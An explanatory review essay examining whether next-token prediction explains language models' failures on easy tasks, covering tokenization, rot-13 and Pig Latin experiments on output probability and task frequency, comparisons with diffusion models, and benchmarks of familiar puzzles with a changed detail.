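# Next-token prediction as an explanation of language model failures on easy tasks

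## What next-token prediction is, and what it would have to explain

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece across trillions of words of text. These models have matched or beaten people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, as Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Yet they have also made mistakes on tasks that a child can do, such as counting the letters in a word.

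One explanation for language models' failures on easy tasks is that they were trained to predict the next token. On this account, a network that learned by predicting likely text keeps favouring likely text when the task requires something else. This is plausible, but it is easy to state so loosely that no experiment could count against it. Testing it requires an exact description of next-token prediction and a list of other possible causes of the failures.

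### Tokens and the training loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, not as a sequence of letters or words. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It receives "apple" as one token and "doesn't" as two.

At each position in a training text, the network gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next and takes its negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. The training loss is the sum of these costs:

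L = − Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far and xₜ₊₁ is the next one. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. During training, the network's input is always the correct earlier tokens, even where it predicted different ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this teacher forcing in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook of the field.

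*Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability*, an rOpenSci software tutorial, uses the smallest GPT-2 to score the tokens in the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree." The first token gets no score because nothing comes before it.

| Token | Probability, given all earlier tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.00002 | 10.9 |
| doesn | 0.004 | 5.50 |
| 't | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
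| fall | 0.027 | 3.60 |
| far | 0.054 | 2.91 |
| from | 0.47 | 0.745 |
| the | 0.81 | 0.207 |
| tree | 0.76 | 0.281 |
| . | 0.27 | 1.30 |

The losses add up to about 25.4. More than two fifths of that comes from "apple", which nobody could have guessed from "The". The losses become small once the proverb is recognisable, but the full stop has a higher loss than "tree" because the sentence might have gone on.

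The loss therefore covers everything in a text, and any one skill contributes very little to it, so a model can get better on average while getting worse at a particular task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) documents a case in Pythia 160M, a small research model with public training snapshots. Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, while its accuracy on a simple forced-choice task dropped below chance and then recovered.

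### Generation and later training

To write text, a program runs the trained network in a loop, a process called autoregressive generation. It picks a next token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The rule for picking, called decoding, is separate from the network. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, with only four words to choose from, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" at a probability of 0.44. A program that draws at random according to these probabilities will pick another word more than half the time. Lowering a setting called temperature to 0.1 shifts probability toward the more likely words and raises the probability of "all" to 0.95.

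During generation, unlike in training, the network's input includes its own earlier output, along with any mistakes in it. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error more than 85% of the time. Such errors can compound and spoil the output even of a network that has learned to predict each step almost perfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this problem must be kept separate from failures that arise under teacher forcing.

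Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same next-token loss, but on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, because it rewards whole responses, for example those that human raters prefer. Developers also use it to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

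A finished chatbot is thus the product of more than one objective. This is one of Millière and Buckner's two objections to the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, which they call the "redescription fallacy". Their other objection is that a learning objective describes how a system came about and leaves open what the system now does. Both objections count against the crude version of the explanation. The version worth testing makes the more modest claim that the first objective had effects on the model that later training has not removed.

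### Why the objective alone rules out no task

For any probability distribution over texts, the chain rule of probability gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for every distribution. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that every distribution over texts has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly, and that sampling from that predictor token by token gives the same results as sampling whole texts. If an archive contained a correct answer after every question about spelling, a perfect next-token predictor for that archive would spell perfectly, so the form of the objective does not rule out perfect spelling.

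*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that predicting left to right is only one way to factorise a distribution over texts. Another order would describe the same texts, but the network would have to solve different problems along the way.

The argument's first limit is computational. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some distributions a whole text is easy to score while its next-token probabilities are intractably hard to compute. One example is texts that consist of a logical formula followed by variable values that make it true. Checking a finished text is quick, but writing the first value correctly requires determining whether any solution begins with it. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no model of feasible size can do that for all long formulas. Spelling and counting are far easier,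 so this result doesn't explain failures on them. Writing one token at a time also doesn't by itself limit what a model can compute. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can in principle carry out any computation if it can keep extending a text and reading it back through a moving window.

A second limit is that training may not find a perfect predictor even if one exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing itself causes this failure. However, according to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a model that comes close enough to minimising the loss writes continuations, many tokens long, that no tester of limited size can distinguish from real training text. A low enough loss therefore makes long passages resemble the training text, but it does not ensure that they are correct where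 that text is wrong or lacks the relevant information.

### What "easy" means

The tasks in question are easy for people, but human ability is an odd standard for a next-token predictor, because people are worse at predicting tokens than even a small language model. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages of web text, and showed them the right token after each guess. The players got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice helped little. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they ended up between 26% and 32%.

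Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, though they could not say whether this was because of the tokens or some other effect of the filter. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was the real continuation and how sure they were. They again did worse than small models, but this is weaker evidence because people are bad at giving calibrated odds and could choose from only eleven percentages.

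Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, likewise report that since about 2022, models that predict text better have matched human reading times less closely. They attribute this to the models' better memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by age twelve, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. A model can also recall the exact wording of a passage many pages back.

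People still write more coherent prose than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all the plausible ones. So a model's failure on an "easy" task is surprising by human standards, but the surprise is not evidence about what caused the failure. To judge how hard a task is for a model, one would ask how many steps it takes, how often it appears in the training text, how probable the right answer is as a piece of text, and whether the tokens show the details that matter.

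### The candidate causes

Surveys of model failures tend to group different causes together. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe many core weaknesses of language models as "downstream of the NTP objective" (NTP is next-token prediction). Their list includes greedy decoding, which is a choice about how to generate text, and the mismatch between tokens and letters, which the tokenizer creates. A model trained on a different objective with the same tokens would face the same mismatch. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report attempts to trace weaknesses in basic cognitive skills to the attention mechanism, the objective and the lack of any experience beyond text. For biased judgements they add the training data and post-training. This is a fair summary of the literature, but as an explanation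 it rules out almost no possible cause.

Suppose that a chatbot, asked to spell "umbrella" backwards, drops a letter. At least seven things might be behind it:

- The objective: training rewarded probable text, and "allerbmu" is an improbable string, so the output drifts towards something more familiar.
- The training data: few texts contain words spelled backwards, so the network had little practice.
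- The tokenizer: the word arrives in one or two pieces, with no separate mark for each letter.
- The architecture: the network performs a fixed number of operations per token, and these may not suffice.
- The learned representations: the network could have encoded each letter with its position, but training never brought this about.
- Decoding: the right letter had the highest probability, and the random draw picked another.
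- Post-training: instruction tuning taught the model to answer at once, where writing the letters out first would have helped.

The effects of the training objective and the training data are the hardest to separate, because "probable" means probable in the training text. It helps to distinguish task frequency, which is how often a kind of task appears in training, from output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. Almost any learner does worse at tasks it has rarely practised, but if errors rise as the answer becomes less probable while the task stays the same, that points more specifically to a system built to predict text.

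### Three claims inside "representational limit"

A common rival to the objective is a representational limit, and the phrase covers three separate claims.

The strongest claim is that the architecture cannot compute the answer. Proofs of this kind exist, but *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) points out that they depend heavily on assumptions about numerical precision, the depth of the network and the number of intermediate tokens it may write. A failure in practice does not establish such a limit, because a trained model may not have learned to do everything its architecture can provably do.

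Another claim, the usual complaint about tokenizers, is that the input hides the needed information. *Say Anything but This* (2026) blames tokenizers for reasoning errors that arise because different token sequences can spell the same text and models do not treat them as equivalent. The paper calls this an "architectural constraint", which shows how easily explanations based on the input are confused with explanations based on the architecture. Tokenization also makes letters harder to recover without removing the information about them. Boman observes that the number of times a letter occurs in a text equals the sum of its occurrences in the separate tokens. A network that had stored the spelling of every token could add them up.

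The third and weakest claim is that the model has not formed a usable representation, although its architecture and input would allow one. The next-token objective may be why the representation never formed, so this claim need not compete with an explanation based on that objective.

The three problems need different remedies. Only a different network or more intermediate steps can overcome the first. Spelling the word out with spaces should fix the second. Further training of the same network on the same tokens could be enough to fix the third.

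### Four tests

The most direct test is to change only the objective and keep the network, texts and tokenizer the same. If the error disappears, the objective contributed to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran this test by training networks to predict several answer tokens at once, without giving them the correct earlier ones.

Researchers can also change only the data or the task frequency, either by retraining a model on different text or by giving a trained model a common and a rare version of a task that require the same steps. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them, so the limited data had not prevented them from learning the general rule.

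The third test changes only the architecture. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried their path-finding task on a Transformer, the standard design, and on Mamba, which uses a running summary of the text instead of attention. Both models failed. Because the two designs are so different, the failure is less likely to come from something specific to either one, although they might still share a weakness.

The last test is to look inside the model for the right answer. A linear probe, a simple regression on the network's internal activations, can show that the answer is present but not that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to alter the activations and watch the output. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural damaged subject–verb agreement, so the model had been using that information. If the right answer is present inside the model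 but the output is wrong, neither the architecture nor the input prevented the model from computing the answer, and the error arises between that computation and the output.

Each of these tests measures a difference in error rates, and Boman warns against inferring too much from such a difference. An intervention that reduces errors shows that the system is sensitive to it, but does not identify a single cause, because a change early in the process alters everything after it. For instance, respelling a word with spaces changes the tokens, but it also lengthens the text and makes it look like a different kind of exercise.

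The training objective is also hard to test because it can't be changed in a running model. Boman's scheme divides a running model into parts on which one can intervene, including the tokens, the activations, the decoding rule and the text written so far, but not the objective. The objective affects the running model only through the weights, which also reflect the training data and post-training. Isolating its effect requires training again, which outsiders can afford only for small models. For commercial chatbots, they have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly whether errors become more frequent when the correct answer is improbable text.

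## Decoding simple ciphers and other exact text tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for indirect evidence of this kind. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 small text puzzles with only one right answer, such as undoing a simple cipher, and varied how probable that answer was as a piece of English. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models. The two papers are the fullest statement of the view that failures on easy tasks stem from next-token prediction.

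### Predicting errors from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, after the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. They work out what problem shaped a system and use that to predict its mistakes. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, so a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memory. In tests of it, they do better than scrub jays, related birds that depend far less on buried food. Adaptations to an old problem can also cause trouble later. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and people, who walk on two, get back pain.

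A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in text from the Internet, and this training will lead it to absorb the statistics of word sequences in that text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that these statistics would affect its answers even on tasks where they are irrelevant, such as reversing a list.

Treating a model as a next-token predictor suggests useful tests that people might not otherwise think of. To check whether a model can decode a cipher, an engineer would probably encrypt some ordinary sentences and look at the output. Ordinary sentences are all fairly probable, so this test wouldn't show that the model does worse on improbable ones.

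The predictions are about which tasks are harder for a language model, not whether it can do them at all. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues mostly used the plainest possible prompts, and they count any setting that shows the predicted difference as support, even if a better prompt would raise both scores to 100%. This standard is lenient, but the predictions could still have failed, since improbable answers might have been no harder than probable ones.

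### How a prior can beat the right answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People on puzzle forums use rot-13 to hide hints from readers who don't want them. Decoding takes no judgement, because each coded message has exactly one original.

McCoy and colleagues treat decoding as a search for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

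P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The prior, P(output), is the candidate's output probability. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is zero for every sentence except the right one. Multiplying zero by any prior gives zero, so the prior makes no difference. A trained network always assigns some likelihood to near misses, so the prior helps determine which candidate it chooses.

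One of GPT-4's errors shows how this can go wrong. The correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 "chanted" is "punagrq", while "changed" would be "punatrq", so a single letter tells them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's knowledge of the cipher favours "chanted" by 60 to 1, but that "changed" is 200 times more probable in that sentence. Then

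odds of "chanted" against "changed" = 60 × 1/200 = 0.3

This gives "chanted" a probability of 23% and "changed" 77%. The wrong word is more probable even though the letters strongly favor the right one. A program that always picks the more probable word would make this mistake every time.

More training on the cipher would raise the likelihood ratio in favour of the right word, "chanted". At 2,000 to 1, "chanted" would have a probability of 91%. If the network had learned nothing about the cipher, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and its answer would depend only on the prior.

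Accuracy should therefore rise with the probability of the right answer whenever the network is at all unsure, which is nearly always. Accuracy should also be higher on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty, because a network that has seen few examples of a task will have a noisier likelihood. The probability of the input should matter less, because networks can usually handle new inputs. It should affect accuracy only where the network needs to have seen that particular input before.

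None of this requires the network to do Bayesian calculations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the argument as a computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves but not how it solves it.

### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues set 11 tasks for 2023 and 2024 versions of five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose tasks hard enough to produce errors, because they couldn't study what makes errors more common if the models never made any. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words.

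The high-probability answers were 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news service. RoBERTa, a small language model, generated medium-probability versions by replacing some of the words with grammatical but unlikely ones. Shuffling all but the first and last words of these versions produced the low-probability answers. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each replacement had as many letters and tokens as the original word, so the improbable answers were not longer. A separate spelling test had confirmed that the models could identify the letters in their tokens.

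GPT-4's accuracy fell on all five tasks on which McCoy and colleagues varied the text of the answer:

| Task | High-probability answer | Low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

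The article task has the largest drop, but it is weaker evidence than the cipher or the reversal. Its input and output are nearly the same text, so McCoy and colleagues could not cleanly separate their effects, although further tests suggested that the output was responsible. In the acronym task, every answer was a real seven-letter word, either common, such as STOPPED, or rare, such as GAMELIN. GPT-4 did slightly worse on the rare words, while GPT-3.5 dropped from 39% to 18%.

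Output probability had a statistically significant effect across the five models in all but two cases. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher whatever the answer was, and Claude 3 showed no clear difference on acronyms. The models were also often better at counting lists when the total was a common number, such as a multiple of ten.

Lower accuracy could have many causes, so McCoy and colleagues also tried to predict which wrong answer a model would give. They changed one word by hand in each of the probable sentences, altering at most two letters, so that the sentence stayed grammatical but became odd. They then encrypted the sentences in rot-13. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded them, they gave the original word more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. For example, a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one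 to collaborate with "others". This is the best evidence in the two papers for the prior's influence, because difficulty with odd sentences alone would not explain these particular mistakes.

### Common and rare versions of a task

To test the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared tasks that look equally hard but occur unequally often in Internet text. They estimated the frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. In C4, the most common cipher shifts are 13, 1 and 3. Writers use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest example, and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar did.

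GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. Its accuracy was 2% with a shift of 2 and below 3% with all the other shifts. A person who can move letters back by one or three places can presumably also move them back by two. Claude 3 handled some of the rare shifts well, so it seems to have had a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

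GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which fits the explanation poorly because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mixture of documents, perhaps with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues invented a variant called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. Real variants of Pig Latin differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public text collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 examples that used "way", 46 that used "ay", 26 that used "yay" and 8 that used "hay". GPT-4's accuracy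 rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%. However, rare variants also make the answer less probable as text, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of task frequency from that of output probability. When the two GPT models translated back into English, where the answer is the same for every variant, the variant made no significant difference.

The arithmetic task avoids this problem. GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no such use. It got 33% right on the familiar formula and none on the other. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs so that both formulas had the same answers, the scores were 44% and zero. Telling the model that the familiar formula was a temperature conversion helped, as expected if it had learned the formula from temperatures. But an uninformative opening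 sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped, which task frequency doesn't explain.

GPT-4 was also far better at joining the first letters of words (76%) than the second letters (3%), and at sorting words alphabetically (80%) than in reverse (32%). C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. To test whether sorting backwards is simply harder, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers, for which C4 contains about one and a half times as many mentions of descending order as of ascending order. Its accuracy was 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so it had no general problem with working backwards. This control is good but imperfect, because only sorting words draws on knowledge of the alphabet.

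GPT-4's wrong answers on rare shifts were often unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encrypted with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". It decoded another message as a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Its answers for a shift of 10 were on average 68 letter edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. This is the 1-to-1 case in the Bayesian calculation, in which the message provides almost no usable evidence and the answer is a famous sentence because such sentences have a high prior probability.

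A general preference for probable English can't explain some errors. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision" into "This decryption" and "a donor" into "a cipher", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues trace these words to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. It makes sense for a model trained to continue a text to stay on its subject, but the simple formula doesn't account for this effect because its prior does not depend on the prompt.

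### The weaker effect of the input

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the input instead of the output by having the models encode English sentences in rot-13. GPT-4 got 21% right when the sentence was probable and 11% when it was improbable. Input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The researchers had predicted that birthdays would be an exception, because no rule leads from a person's name to a date of birth and a model can learn the date only from text about that person. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

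Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of the effects of input and output, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice restores the original text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly but encoded only 21% correctly. McCoy and colleagues conclude that having ordinary English in the output matters more than having it in the input.

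The tokenizer may account for part of this gap. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that in GPT-4's tokenizer, text in a Caesar cipher takes up about two and a half times as many tokens as the plain text. A model therefore has to write a longer answer when it encodes a sentence than when it decodes one, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Reversing the order of words is the same operation in both directions and barely changes the number of tokens. GPT-4 still scored 97% when the answer was a normal sentence and 86% when it was a normal sentence with its words reversed, while GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%. The kind of output therefore still affects accuracy when the length is nearly the same.

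### Tests on later models

These scores are out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a German Enigma message that had resisted earlier attempts. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the model chose the message on its own, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, and wrote software to search for the key. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the same model helped Carter Church decipher a letter from 1809 in six hours.

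McCoy and colleagues had expected their tasks to become easy for models that can run code, and saw this as support for their view, since a program works the same way however probable its output is. A solution found by a program reveals little about what happens when the network writes the answer directly. When the key is unknown, codebreakers also need a prior. They recognise a correct solution partly because it reads like language, so the preference for probable text that caused the error with "chanted" can help.

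Other studies have tested whether the effects persist with better prompts and newer models. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time and write down each step. All the words had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Without the steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most of the 25 shifts. With them, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy rose from 26% for the least probable answers to 70% for the most probable. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

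Prabhakar and colleagues found another pattern that neither the prior nor task frequency explains. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This suggests that GPT-4 was carrying out a real procedure, with some chance of error at each step, and moving through the alphabet in whichever direction was shorter. For example, it could undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward. When the researchers posed the same problem with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so its architecture could do the computation, at least when it could write out the steps.

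Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a smaller independent test, with 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. Most of the models they tried failed almost completely, so the result rests on GPT-4o. These are its scores when the prompt left it free to write out its reasoning:

| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
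| Decoding | English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of English words to contamination, meaning that the training text contained enciphered versions of common words and the model memorised them. This explanation fits the encoding scores, because GPT-4o could encode English words only at the shift that is common on the web. It fits the decoding scores less well. Few web pages probably contain English enciphered with a shift of 9, yet GPT-4o decoded twice as many of the English texts as of the nonsense ones at that shift. A bias toward producing real words explains this more easily. Nonsense words may also break into more tokens, a complication that Prabhakar and colleagues avoided by fixing the number of tokens at two.

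The cryptanalysis benchmark also compares the Caesar cipher with Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. The two are about equally simple, but Atbash is rarer in training text. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash. GPT-4o improved from 66% to 90% on the Caesar cipher after seeing one worked example. A worked example should help in this way if rarity hurts by making the likelihood noisy. McCoy's group also retested some of the original tasks on o1, an early reasoning model, and found much higher scores but still some sensitivity to probability.

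### Next-token prediction or learning from text

The effects are therefore real, at least in models from 2023 to 2025, and more than one group has found them. This does not establish that next-token prediction causes them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* attributes them to "the specific objective they were optimized for". McCoy and colleagues are more careful, conceding that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks.

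This concession greatly weakens the objective as an explanation. The task-frequency results compare one shift with another in the same model, which learned both through next-token prediction, so the difference in performance must come from how often each shift appears in the data. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make the general point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by comparing two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain why only one of them can describe how to whisk an egg.

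Like Millière and Buckner, Grzankowski and colleagues object that later training makes a chatbot more than a next-token predictor. McCoy and colleagues left this later training out of their analysis, although all five models in their 2024 paper had been through it. They reasoned that next-token training is much longer and so probably shapes a model more, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. However, their account never relied on the objective alone, because the problem they describe is next-word prediction over Internet text.

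The output-probability results, where the task stays the same, are stronger evidence about the effect of the training objective. But the Bayesian derivation applies to any system that has a noisy likelihood and has learned which texts are probable, whether or not it predicts text from left to right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models a similar conflict, in which a frequent association from training overrides the evidence in the prompt, and estimates its prior purely from frequencies in the training text.

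Other training objectives produce such a prior too. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), they factorise the same distribution over texts as next-token predictors, but in random orders, including left-to-right. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds that they first learn which tokens are possible in a given place and later how frequent each one is. A diffusion model that had learned a cipher imperfectly should therefore also be biased towards probable answers.

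To test whether the next-token objective is responsible, researchers could train two networks on the same text, one to predict the next token and one to fill in hidden tokens, and include just enough enciphered messages for both to decode imperfectly. If accuracy fell equally steeply in both as the answers became less probable, the cause would be learning from text in general. If it fell more steeply in the next-token network, that would point to the training objective. Researchers could also train a third network only on enciphered strings of random letters. It would have no preference for English, so if it too did better on English sentences, that would be evidence against the Bayesian account.

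*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the main comparison is feasible. It compares how one model of each kind learns and how well it writes, with both trained on the same data, computing budget and hardware. The models differed in more than their objective, because only the diffusion model could read in both directions.

A different objective might also change the kind of error without removing it. A next-token model has to write "chanted" or "changed" before it writes "for security reasons". A diffusion model could fill in that phrase first, which would make it even more likely to write "changed".

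### Whether people make the same errors

McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so their comparison with humans relies on earlier psychology research. People read probable sentences more easily than improbable ones and do better on practised tasks than on similar new ones. They also correct odd sentences without noticing. In one experiment, participants who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that she gave the candle to the daughter. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding the altered rot-13 sentences would often write "own" for "owl".

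If they are right, this mistake is not specific to next-token training, because any reader who combines uncertain evidence with strong expectations could make it. They expect people to be much more consistent across shifts, since a person who understands the method can apply it to any number. The least human result in the two papers would then be GPT-4's near-total failure with a shift of 2 despite its success with 1 and 3, which depends more clearly on the training data than on the objective.

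## Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

When given a well-known puzzle with one detail changed, language models often give the solution to the original. The altered puzzle is usually much easier, so its difficulty can't explain the mistake. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with a rare cipher, sometimes writing a line of Hamlet instead of the message.

### A river crossing that needs one trip

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle in which four people want to cross a river with 20 kg of supplies. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40, and their boat carries at most 100 kg. The task is to find the smallest number of crossings. Only Chris and Dusty are light enough to share the boat, so they have to keep bringing it back for the others. The shortest plan takes nine crossings.

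In the altered version the boat carries 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg altogether, so one crossing is enough.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that five trips were needed. It added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kg was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and produced a schedule like the original puzzle's, in which Dusty and Chris take turns bringing the boat back. The schedule still relies on the new limit, because Alex and Brook cross together on the third trip and would have been too heavy for the original boat.

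A bias towards frequent text would produce this sort of answer. Web pages that pose the original puzzle then describe trips back and forth, and the altered version uses nearly all the same words. The familiar continuation therefore starts with a high probability, and a single changed number has to outweigh it, much as a single letter had to outweigh "changed" in the cipher. If this is right, wrong answers should resemble the stock solution and be most common for the puzzles that appear most often in a model's training data. Models should make fewer errors when the same easy problem is posed in unfamiliar words.

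### Ninety-seven puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues collected 97 puzzles common on the web and asked people to make the smallest edit that made each answer obvious. In one puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. The altered version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 lockers open. Gemini answered 10 to both versions, which is right only for the original.

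The puzzle writers were told to try again if large models solved their edit, so models scored lower on the altered puzzles than they would have on a random set of such edits. Four people graded the answers. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also tested a reworded version of the altered puzzle.

| Model | Original, all 97 | Altered, all 97 | Altered, 64 puzzles | Altered and reworded, same 64 |
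|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 18% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 38% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 28% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |

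On the full set, the drop ranged from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The graders also found material carried over from the original puzzle or its solution in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 answers and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer that reproduced the original solution almost exactly in 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20. The answer to one riddle about ducks is three. In an edited version with a chicken in the middle and five ducks around it, o1 said that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken", and answered three.

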